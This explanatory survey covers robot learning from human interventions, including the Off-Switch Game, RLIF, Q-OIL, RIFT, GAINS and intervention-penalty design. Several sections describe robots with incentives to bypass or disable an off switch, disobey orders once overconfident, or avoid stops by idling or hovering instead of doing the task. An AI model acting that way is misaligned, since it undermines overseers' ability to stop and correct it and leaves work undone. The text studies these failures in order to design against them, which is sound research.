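*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two explanations of how people teach by having participants train a virtual animal. One is that teachers expect the learner to maximise its total reward. The other is that they use reward and punishment to tell the learner whether an action was right. The second explanation fitted better, both when people judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. A later paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication,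 Not Reinforcements*, reached the same conclusion.

For a robot that maximises reward, this difference can create a loop. The operator presses "good" when the arm lifts a jar, again when it carries the jar to the carton, and again when it places it. With γ = 0.99, packing a jar earns:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97

Once, the arm puts a jar back on the belt and lifts it again. She doesn't correct the first action, and she praises the second because lifting the jar is the right thing to do then. An arm that repeated these two actions forever would collect about 50 in reward, like the robot stepping back and forth near the loading dock, although here nobody wrote the reward.

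The original TAMER rule avoids this loop. Once the arm has lifted a jar, the predicted score is 1 for carrying it and 0 for putting it back, so the arm carries it. Criticizing the arm every time it put a jar back would also remove nearly all of the loop's value. The operator would probably stop praising the arm after a few rounds, but a reward model trained on her earlier presses would keep rewarding it. It is safer to treat praise as a judgement of single actions and sum only a separate task reward over the long run.

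### Why a robot might let itself be stopped

A robot that loses reward whenever somebody stops it has a reason to avoid stops. A robot that is trying to find out what the person wants can have a reason to allow them, because a stop is informative. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, capture this in a simple model. The robot is considering an action and doesn't know its value U to the person. It has three options:

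- Act at once, bypassing the person, which earns U.
- Switch itself off, which earns 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which earns U, or switches the robot off, which earns 0.

Suppose the arm wants to pack a jar with an unfamiliar lid. This is worth 10 with probability 0.6, and −8 with probability 0.4 because the lid might leak. The operator knows the lid and will stop the arm if it leaks:

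Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 3.2, the expected loss that she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from good outcomes (here 6) and the expected loss from bad ones (3.2).

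The result depends on the stop being linked to the value of the action. If a faulty switch stopped the arm at random four times in ten, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, and the arm would do better to bypass the switch. A learner that treats the operator as part of the machinery has the same reason to bypass it. Orseau and Armstrong instead make the learner indifferent to interruptions.

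### Mistakes, overconfidence and a wrong model of the person

Real operators make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the lid, the value of waiting becomes:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 as long as e is below about 35%, so even a fairly unreliable operator is worth waiting for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they also find that the more certain the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. Their extreme example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

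Overconfidence is more dangerous because a robot with no doubt about a wrong reward has no reason to wait for correction from anyone fallible. Suppose the arm wrongly puts the chance of a good lid at 99%. It then estimates that acting is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 9.98e, so it will bypass any operator who makes a mistake more than about once in 125 decisions. If the true chance is still 60% and the operator is wrong 5% of the time, bypassing her lowers the real expected value from 5.54 to 2.8.

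Making the robot doubt everything isn't a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty reduces the value a robot can produce, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The game also leaves out the time lost to waiting. If the time lost to each question reduces the value by more than 3.2, the arm with the unfamiliar lid should act without asking.

Other objections concern what the person and the robot know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot can learn about its objective only from the button. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the person lacks information that the robot has. An operator who can't see into the carton may stop a good placement, which makes her decision less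 useful to the arm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice under arbitrary ones.

The game has only one round, but a robot at work learns from every decision and becomes more certain. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this with simulated people who give orders. The robot infers the person's weights from her past orders, then does what seems best under those weights, even if she has just ordered something else. If she sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of her is right, this eventually earns more reward than blind obedience. But the robot also obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway, which is fine only as long as its model is right.

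A robot whose model lacks features that matter to the person disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that simply follows orders. For example, suppose the packing arm's only feature is speed, and its reward is a weight times the speed. A positive weight makes the fastest setting best, and a negative one makes the slowest best. No weight makes medium speed the single best choice, so the arm will never settle on it, however often the operator orders it. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still ended up doing better than a robot that always obeys. So designers who aren't sure whether a feature matters should include it, even though a longer list makes it harder to detect missing features.

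The robot can also misjudge how reliable the person is. Milli and colleagues proved that this error doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. It can change the actions of a robot that also uses prior beliefs, although that robot would perform best if its model were right. The proof covers only people whose mistakes follow the assumed pattern, in which worse mistakes are less common, so it doesn't cover an operator who stops the arm to go to lunch.

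Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys all of its first ten orders. After each one, it works out what it would have done if that order were all it knew about the person. With the right features, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this recovered much of the performance that the robot had lost because of missing features, and it did not reduce performance in the long run when the features were complete. The same test would suit the packing arm, but a stop should always take effect immediately, whatever the arm infers from it.

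## Using the intervention itself as a penalty or a bonus

A person can notice that a robot is doing a job badly without being good at the job themselves. An operator who fumbles with the hand controller can still tell when the arm is about to crush a jar, and even a clumsy takeover marks that moment. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake at the last moment instead of staying out of such situations. The timing of the intervention is more useful here than the braking, because it shows that something went wrong in the few seconds before it.

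A learner can turn the timing of human takeovers into a reward. Most versions penalize the robot for each takeover, while a newer one gives a bonus for the actions the person takes.

### Distance driven, disengagements and bad states

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the run ended when the safety driver took over. They set no explicit penalty, but a takeover was still costly because it cut off all later reward. With their discount of 0.9, a car at a steady speed v expects

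v + 0.9v + 0.81v + … = 10v

so each takeover cost about as much as ten steps of driving.

The network started with random weights. One version first compressed each camera image into a short code, and after 11 training runs and 15 minutes it drove the whole stretch without help. A version that used the raw pixels took 35 runs and still needed one intervention. Driving straight at constant speed needed 11 interventions. The results for the trained versions come from the best model of each type, tested on the road it had trained on, so the experiment mainly shows that takeovers can be enough of a signal to learn a simple task.

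The safety driver sometimes had to take over because someone else wanted to use the road, so the system had an "undo" command that discarded the run and restored the network to its earlier state. Without it, the car would have lost reward for meeting other traffic. Kendall and colleagues also warned that a car trained with this reward may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK, and that the training signal gets weaker as interventions become rare.

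Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, used takeovers to train a forecast. A small wheeled robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person switched off its autonomy (a *disengagement*) when it hit something or strayed into the street or a driveway. From the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering actions, a network learned to predict the probability dₕ of a disengagement at each future step h. The robot then searched for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

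cost = sum over steps of dₕ + α‖aₕ − g‖²

Here aₕ is the steering action, g is the desired heading and α sets how much the heading matters. The test routes had no junctions, so α was 0 and the robot only had to avoid disengagements. It controlled only its steering, so it couldn't avoid them by standing still.

The training data covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements with LaND, 13.4 with imitation learning, and 2.0 with the algorithm from *Learning to Drive in a Day*, using a reward of −1 per disengagement and 0 otherwise. This is a weak test of penalties because the car in *Learning to Drive in a Day* had practised with its own policy, while all the methods here learned from the same recordings. Kahn and colleagues also had no access to the original code. In another test, further training on data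 from a 1.3 km route raised LaND's average on that route from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, though some of this gain may come from familiarity with it.

Spencer and colleagues also used the stretches in which nobody intervened. Their method, which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, describe in more detail, learns a cost score Q(s, a) and picks the action with the lowest score. The recorded steps put conditions on the scores:

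- The robot's actions well before an intervention were good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Its last actions before the intervention were bad, so Q(s, a) > B.
- The person's own actions should score lower than any alternative in the same state.

B is a fixed threshold, set to 0. The method can also label the first moments after a takeover as bad, because the robot is still in trouble then. In a driving task, the method learned to avoid collisions with about one minute of human control in total.

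This score is not a sum of future costs, so a person has to choose how far back the bad stretch goes. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same labels and warns that such methods work well only if people intervene consistently.

### RLIF, a penalty just before each takeover

RLIF uses ordinary value learning to trace the blame back. It starts with a policy, a supervisor and a dataset D, which can already contain a few demonstrations. It then repeats these steps:

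1. Train the policy on all of D with reinforcement learning.
2. Run the policy while the supervisor watches.
3. If she intervenes at step t, store the previous step (the state, the robot's action and the state it led to) with a reward of −1.
4. If she doesn't intervene at step t, store the previous step with a reward of 0.
5. Add the new steps to D and start again.

After intervening, the human can keep control for a few steps, and those steps also go into the dataset D. The learner uses no task reward, and it must be off-policy because D mixes the human's actions with the robot's.

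The penalty applies to one step, but it also lowers the values of earlier actions. Suppose the operator takes over 20 steps after the arm swings a jar too fast. With γ = 0.99, the fast swing has a value of −0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.82 if nothing the arm does after the swing can prevent the takeover. If a careful swing leads to a takeover only one time in ten, its value is about −0.08. RLIF therefore favors careful swings, unlike imitation of the rescue.

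All this assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly. Most of the experiments used a simulated supervisor who intervened with a probability of about 95% if

Qref(s, her action) > Qref(s, robot's action) + δ

and about 5% otherwise. Qref is the value function she judges by, and δ is her tolerance. This separates her judgement from her skill, so she can be good at recognising bad actions and poor at producing good ones. Under this assumption, Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most:

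min(shortfall of the policy she judges by, shortfall of her own actions) + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from theirs. The matching limit for DAgger contains only the shortfall of her own actions, so RLIF has the better guarantee when she judges better than she steers.

The table shows some of the results. Results for the pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen, are success rates. Scores for the two simulated walking robots are scaled so that 100 matches a reference expert.

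| Task and skill of the intervening expert | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Two-legged walker, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Two-legged walker, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| One-legged hopper, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF's lead is largest when the expert performs poorly. RLIF didn't lead in every case, since HG-DAgger reached 113 on the walker when the best expert took over at random for 85% of the steps. Random interventions contain no information about the robot's mistakes, yet RLIF did fairly well with them on the hopper. The 50 expert runs in its starting data probably account for some of that.

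These supervisors were also excellent judges. When Luo and colleagues gave the weakest walker expert a less accurate value function to judge by, the score fell from 103 to 67, and with a very poor value function it fell to 34. On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate. So human timing can be good enough, at least for short tasks where mistakes are easy to see.

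### When people actually step in

An operator may ignore a bad action if little is at stake or if taking over is a nuisance. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put both considerations into a formula:

P(intervention) = Φ(Q(her action) − expected Q(robot's action) − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The middle term depends on what she *expects* the robot to do, because she usually has to decide before it acts.

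Suppose c = 1 and she expects the arm to knock a jar off the bench. If the jar is glass, her own action is better by 3, and she intervenes with probability Φ(2) ≈ 98%. If it is plastic, her action is better by only 0.5, and the probability is Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31%. Her inaction is therefore more informative near a glass jar. If she leaves the arm alone there, she almost certainly expects it to behave well, whereas near a plastic jar she may just not care enough to intervene.

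MILE trains the policy alongside a second network that represents the supervisor's expectations. The two predict when the supervisor will intervene, and the policy also learns to predict the corrections. With equal numbers of interventions, MILE matched or beat RLIF, HG-DAgger and Sirius on four simulated tasks, but it had an advantage because the simulated people intervened according to its own formula. On a real arm, it learned to put a block through a matching hole with 80% success after 12 supervised runs. In a study with ten people, the formula predicted interventions better than an ordinary classifier did. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that the formula considers only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

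*Q-OIL* suggests that people tend to intervene when the robot stops making progress. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. The team also trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function to judge every action. Before a takeover, the value of the robot's situation had usually levelled off or fallen over several steps. The robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, when people intervened as when they didn't.

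The team turned this into a rule that predicts an intervention when progress over the last nine steps falls below a threshold. The best-fitting threshold was −0.158, so the rule responds more to a clear setback than to a pause. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the interventions, while a rule based on the quality of single actions identified 45%. But only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were interventions, compared with 11.4% for the other rule. Recent progress is a better predictor than the latest action, but neither predicts individual interventions well.

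RLIF's −1 therefore often falls on a step that was no worse than the ones around it. The penalty still discourages the arm from getting stuck, but the learner needs more data to identify which earlier action caused the problem. When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. HIL-SERL also failed, and it doesn't use the timing of interventions as a reward, so badly placed penalties can't be the whole explanation.

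The people's corrections were poor too. By the strong policy's estimates, their corrective actions left the robot about 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for complete human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from success. Depending on the person, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases. Participants steered with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views, so an operator standing next to a real arm might do better.

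### A bonus for the person's actions

Q-OIL gives a small bonus b to every step on which a person controls the robot. The corrections may be clumsy, but they often lead the robot towards parts of the task it would rarely reach by trial and error. The bonus encourages the robot to try similar actions, and the task reward then determines which it keeps.

With a single value function, this would go badly wrong. Suppose the arm can place a jar properly, which is worth 0.8, or wedge it against the carton's flap. The operator frees a wedged jar in 20 steps, each with a bonus of 0.025, and the arm learns to repeat her motions. From the wedged position, the task reward it can expect is 0.6. Ignoring the discount, a single value function gives:

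Placing the jar: 0.8

Wedging it: 0.6 + 20 × 0.025 = 1.1

The arm would learn to wedge jars because wedging leads to the bonuses. More generally, a single value function assigns high value to whatever made the person intervene.

Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. The first learns only from the task reward r. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes its estimate of everything later from the first:

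Task target: r + γQtask(s′, a′)

Optimistic target: r + bonus + γQtask(s′, a′)

The policy shifts towards actions with a high optimistic value. Wedging the jar is the robot's own action, so it gets no bonus and its value is 0.6 under both functions. The operator's first move to free the jar gets a bonus, which raises its optimistic value to 0.6 + 0.025 = 0.625. Once the jar is wedged, the arm will favour her move over another worth 0.61, but the bonus doesn't encourage it to wedge the jar.

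In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5. With a single value function, the success rate fell as the bonus grew. Q-OIL also imitates the corrections with a small weight, so the fairest comparison is with the same method without the bonus. After training on top of a VLA, a two-armed robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials with the bonus and 0% without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten trials with the bonus and 30% without it. People also had to intervene less during training with the bonus. The difference in pouring could partly be luck, but the difference on the backpack task is hard to explain that way.

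The bonus matters less as interventions become rare, because it appears in a shrinking share of the training data. But the old bonuses stay in that data, so the robot could keep a clumsy habit for some time.

### Late and inconsistent interventions

A bonus after the takeover doesn't rule out a penalty before it. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, leave a pretrained policy unchanged and train a second one to adjust its actions. This second policy learns from the person's corrections, from a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure, and from a penalty on the robot's last three actions before an intervention:

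0.05, then 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, then 0.05 × 0.6² = 0.018

The last action gets the largest penalty because it is the most likely to have caused the intervention. Only the first two interventions in an attempt count, so frequent interventions can't make a successful attempt score like a failed one. The total penalty is at most 2 × 0.098 ≈ 0.2, or 2% of the reward for success.

The small penalty seems to help. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular interventions. Without imitating the corrections, it reached only 20%, so imitation was more important than the penalty. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested this on only one task. The three penalised actions cover less than half a second, so for mistakes that develop more slowly, the method depends on value learning to carry the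 penalty back to earlier actions.

Operators' reaction times vary, even when the same person watches the same video again. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marks the same person made on the same video differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. So a fixed window before an intervention can't suit both a prompt reaction and one that comes three seconds later.

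Like RLIF, GAINS penalizes the step before an intervention. The penalty is −1, and success earns a reward of 10. To handle the inconsistency, GAINS learns a range of possible returns for each action, while most methods learn only the average. During training, the robot considers several actions and picks the one with the highest average return over its worse outcomes, for example the worst 70%.

Suppose one way of gripping a jar always returns 7, while another returns 10 eight times in ten and −1 otherwise:

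Ordinary average: 7 against 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8

Average of the worst 70%: 7 against (0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.7 ≈ 6.9

The robot would choose the risky grip using the ordinary average and the reliable grip using the cautious one. In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues report as 44% above RLIF's rate. Without the cautious choice, success fell by 13.4% and the robot broke safety limits more often. In these simulations, people decided when to intervene but trained policies supplied the corrections, so these were probably better than human ones. GAINS also reached over 90% success on two real tasks within an hour.

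The range of returns doesn't show why an action sometimes ends in an intervention. The robot may have been unlucky, or a nervous operator may have been on shift. GAINS makes the robot cautious in both cases.

### How large the penalty should be

An intervention penalty competes with the reward for the job. Suppose an attempt to pack a jar is worth 0.9 on average and leads to 0.5 interventions on average. With a penalty p per intervention, an attempt is worth 0.9 − 0.5p. Leaving the jar on the belt is worth 0 if nobody intervenes. The arm should therefore attempt the job only if:

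0.9 − 0.5p > 0, that is, p < 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

With a penalty of 2, every attempt costs the arm 0.1 on average, and the best policy is to leave the jars alone.

The penalty also has to be large enough to change the arm's behaviour. Suppose a slower, more careful method lowers the value of the job to 0.8 and the number of interventions to 0.2. It beats the faster method if:

0.8 − 0.2p > 0.9 − 0.5p, that is, p > 0.33

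A penalty between 0.33 and 1.8 would therefore work here. An arm that has learned the careful method will keep packing at any penalty below 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, but one that has learned only the fast method will stop packing at 1.8.

Early in training, the limit on the penalty can be much lower. If an untrained arm needs three interventions per jar, the limit is 0.3 even if the job is still worth 0.9, which is too low to make the careful method worthwhile later. As with crash penalties, the remedy is to start with a small penalty and raise it later, or to start from a reasonably good policy.

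The hardest job the robot is supposed to do should set the limit on the penalty, because averages over different jobs can be misleading. An awkward jar might be worth 0.6 and need 1.5 interventions, which gives a limit of 0.4 per intervention. With a penalty of 1, the arm would pack the ordinary jars and leave the awkward ones.

The calculation changes if the operator also intervenes when the arm does nothing. If each jar it ignores leads to one intervention, idling is worth −p, and the attempt is better at any penalty. But an operator with only a stop button has no reason to press it when the arm is idle. Pronovost and colleagues study robots that learn from an emergency stop without knowing the task reward. Such a robot, trained with RLIF's penalties, gains nothing from doing the job, so if idling is safe, any chance of an intervention makes attempting the job worse than idling. A simulated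 lander, for instance, could avoid every penalty by never approaching the ground.

Published penalties vary widely relative to the reward for success. In Res-HIL, penalties add up to at most about 0.2 per attempt, while the reward for success is 12 higher than for failure. If running out of time counts as a failure, trying is better than idling once the chance of success exceeds 0.2 / 12, or about 1.7%. In GAINS, the penalty for one intervention is a tenth of the reward for success. The box task allowed up to 15 interventions per attempt, so a successful run could still end with a negative total. The cautious choice gives the penalty even more weight because it ignores the best outcomes.

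Interventions that have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour shouldn't count. If 0.2 of the 0.5 interventions per jar happen because a colleague walks past, penalising only the other 0.3 raises the limit from 1.8 to 3. It also gives the arm one less reason to avoid being stopped, though any remaining penalty is still a reason to avoid it.

For each type of job, the limit on the penalty is the average task reward per attempt divided by the average number of penalised interventions. Both averages can come from the intervention log, and the limit should be recalculated after each round of training. If the penalty is close to the limit for any job, it should be lowered before the next round, because once the arm stops attempting that job, it no longer produces the data that would show the penalty was too high.

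## When the robot avoids the task and not only the mistake

A robot that learns only from intervention penalties can score as well by idling as by doing the job perfectly. Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate this in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently. Their supervisor was a program that could only trigger an emergency stop, and it did so whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground.

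Unlike a car that stays parked because of a large crash penalty, the lander gave up no reward for its safety.

### Why several policies tie for the fewest interventions

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less because of the discount. Call this frequency d(s, a), and let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes on that action. The policy's intervention rate is then:

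I(d) = sum over all states and actions of d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

If a lander spends 4% of its steps descending fast near the ground and the supervisor stops half of those, the rate is 2%.

The robot could mix any two policies by tossing a coin before each attempt to choose which one to follow, and its frequencies would then be the average of theirs. The set of possible frequencies therefore has no dents or holes. With a finite number of states and actions, it also has flat sides, like a cut gem in many dimensions. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through this shape. It is lowest either at a single corner or along a whole edge or flat side. Pronovost and colleagues call this region the *minimal-intervention face*.

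If the face is a single corner, avoiding interventions fully determines the robot's behaviour. Otherwise many policies tie, as in this invented example:

| Policy | Interventions per attempt | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-prone landing | 0.6 | 40% |
| Gentle landing | 0 | 95% |
| Hovering | 0 | 0% |

Landing gently and hovering both avoid interventions, and so does any mixture of the two. For example, a craft that hovers on every other attempt needs no interventions and lands 47.5% of the time. Training on the interventions rules out the crash-prone policy but gives the learner no reason to prefer any of the others.

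Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true performance between any two policies on the face, where a smaller difference means a more informative supervisor. Here the difference is 95 percentage points, so the stops are a poor guide to the task. A supervisor who intervened on every action that differed from the best policy's would leave only that policy on the face, while one who intervened on a single bad action in a single state would leave nearly every policy there.

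The face also excludes some actions that don't themselves trigger a stop. For example, a lander that dives from high up may pass the supervisor's test at first but end up falling too fast to brake before it reaches the ground.

### Breaking the tie with a prior policy

A robot at work can usually do its job to some extent already, for example because it has imitated demonstrations. Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), the method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, uses this *prior policy* π₀ to choose among the tied policies. It maximises the expected sum over all steps of:

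γᵗ × [−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀)]

The first term penalises interventions. The second penalises moving away from the prior, and ω (omega) sets its weight. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities in a state are from the old ones:

D(π, π₀) = sum over actions of π(a | s) × ln[π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

Suppose the crash-prone policy is the prior, and near the ground it lets the craft fall on 80% of steps and fires the engine on 20%. The gentle policy changes this to 60% and 40%, while the hovering one always fires:

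Gentle landing: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.10

Hovering: 1 × ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61

If the gentle policy differs from the prior in this way for 50 steps and the hovering one for 200, the totals are about 5 and 322. With ω = 0.001, and ignoring the discount, the scores are:

Crash-prone landing: −0.6

Gentle landing: −0.001 × 5 = −0.005

Hovering: −0.001 × 322 ≈ −0.32

The gentle landing now scores higher than the crash. If ω were 0.2, the gentle landing would score −1 and the robot would keep crashing. The exact value mattered less in the experiments, where RIFT worked about equally well over a range in which the largest ω was 10 to 100 times the smallest.

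Pronovost and colleagues prove that as ω shrinks towards zero, RIFT in effect discards every policy with avoidable interventions and then rewards each remaining action by ln π₀(a | s). This reward still favours acting as the prior would, and the prior tries to land. Under RLIF, the corresponding reward is zero everywhere. They also prove that RIFT's best policy never has a higher intervention rate than the prior, but there is no such guarantee for success at the task.

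### Lenient, late and mistaken supervisors

In the lander simulation, RIFT avoided the stops by landing. Pronovost and colleagues then varied the supervisor. In most of their tests, the supervisor judged single actions by their value, much as in the RLIF experiments, and they changed how large a shortfall it tolerated. RLIF did well with strict supervisors and got worse as they became more lenient. RIFT improved on the prior at every level of leniency, and its lead was largest with lenient supervisors and a good prior. With RLIF, a simulated running robot avoided the task in a milder way, bouncing up and down while moving forward slowly.

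They also made the supervisor late or unreliable. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded:

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of the steps it should stop | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 90% of good attempts | 67% | 91% |
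| Wrongly stops 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF figures are uncertain by up to 25 points, but most of the gaps are too large for that to matter. Late stops put the penalty on steps long after the mistake, while missed stops only weaken it. False stops hurt RIFT more because they cut attempts short, so the learner rarely reaches the later steps. In the last row, RIFT no longer has an advantage.

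RIFT can go beyond its prior. When the team extended the stop zone to cover descents that even the expert policy made, RIFT learned to approach more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second try. But it can't make up for everything the supervisor overlooks. When supervisors judged only horizontal criteria, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground.

The choice of prior also matters. Pronovost and colleagues deliberately built an unhelpful prior by training a policy only on the intervention penalty. The policy landed successfully in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate, because the prior contained no information beyond what the stops had supplied. A packing arm's policy that had learned to leave jars on the belt would be a similarly poor prior, since RIFT would reward the arm for leaving them there.

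No other way of breaking the tie works for every task. Whichever policy a method picks from the face, every other policy there differs in how often it takes some action in some state. If the true reward favors another policy because of that difference, the method has picked the wrong one.

All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, which is a serious limitation. *Q-OIL* ranked six learning methods by their success with real people and with simulated supervisors. A simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress reproduced the human ranking exactly, while one that judged single actions, as most of those in the RIFT experiments did, matched it less well. People who step in when progress stalls would also interrupt a hovering lander, so task avoidance may be less common with them than in these simulations, but only if they can do more than press stop.

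### A stop that counts as the end

The way software records a stop can cause task avoidance even without a penalty. The obvious choice is to mark the stopped step as *terminal*, which tells the learner that no further reward can follow. Suppose a robot is in a state where it expects future rewards worth 5, and a stop costs 1. With γ = 0.99, the learning target for the last action is:

No stop: 0.99 × 5 = 4.95

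Stop, not terminal: −1 + 0.99 × 5 = 3.95

Stop, terminal: −1

Marking a stop as terminal raises its effective penalty from 1 to almost 6. When Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero but left the stops terminal, the lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They recommend ending the attempt but keeping the value of the next state in the target, as in the second line. A step that breaks a jar should stay terminal, because the robot can no longer pack the jar.

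### Avoidance that wears off

A robot can also forget what it learned to avoid. Suppose the packing arm crushes 50 jars in its first 10,000 steps, receives a penalty for each, and learns to grip softly. The crushed jars make up 0.5% of its training data. After a million steps without another breakage, they make up 0.005%, and a memory that keeps only recent steps no longer contains them. Every update to the network slightly shifts its estimates for hard grips, and almost nothing in the data corrects them. Eventually the estimate for a hard grip rises above the estimate for a soft one, and the arm crushes another jar. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting*.

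Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, reproduced the problem in a very simple game. The player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. A Q-learning network soon learned to stay near the top without falling. With more training, it drifted to always moving uphill.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained agents on the video game Pong and declared it a catastrophe if the paddle came near the bottom of the screen. Their penalty was larger than the best possible score for an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worth it. Agents that received only this penalty went on causing catastrophes at a low rate. To find the cause, the team took an agent that had mastered the game and counted its attempts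 at a catastrophe, with learning on or off and with or without randomness in its choice of actions:

| Attempted catastrophes per 1,000 episodes | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most probable action | 79 | 0 |

While the network was still learning, the probability of a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. Removing the randomness didn't help during learning, but switching off the learning did. This is a problem for a robot that is supposed to keep learning while it works.

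### Blocking the action instead of penalising it

Saunders and colleagues tested a remedy that puts a separate network between the agent and the game. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame. If the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The team then trained a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker replaced the person permanently and didn't change while the agent learned, so it could still block catastrophic actions if the agent forgot to avoid them.

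The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or in Space Invaders, where a catastrophe meant shooting their own defences, and they still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't stop. A learner that keeps exploring can try harmful actions that a learned filter doesn't recognise, so such a filter shouldn't be the only safeguard.

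The human time depends mainly on how rare the dangerous moments are:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. For the packing arm, it is therefore much faster to record dangerous grips early, or to stage them with empty jars, than to wait for a competent arm to make mistakes.

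### How wide the danger zone should be

Lipton and colleagues keep the memory of past catastrophes in a second network, which they call a *fear model*. After each catastrophe, they store the last few states before it in a "danger" collection and the earlier ones in a "safe" collection. The fear model F trains on equal numbers from both, so the danger examples never shrink to a tiny share of its data. It outputs the probability that a catastrophe is close, and the Q-learning target becomes:

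r + γ max Q(s′, a) − λF(s′)

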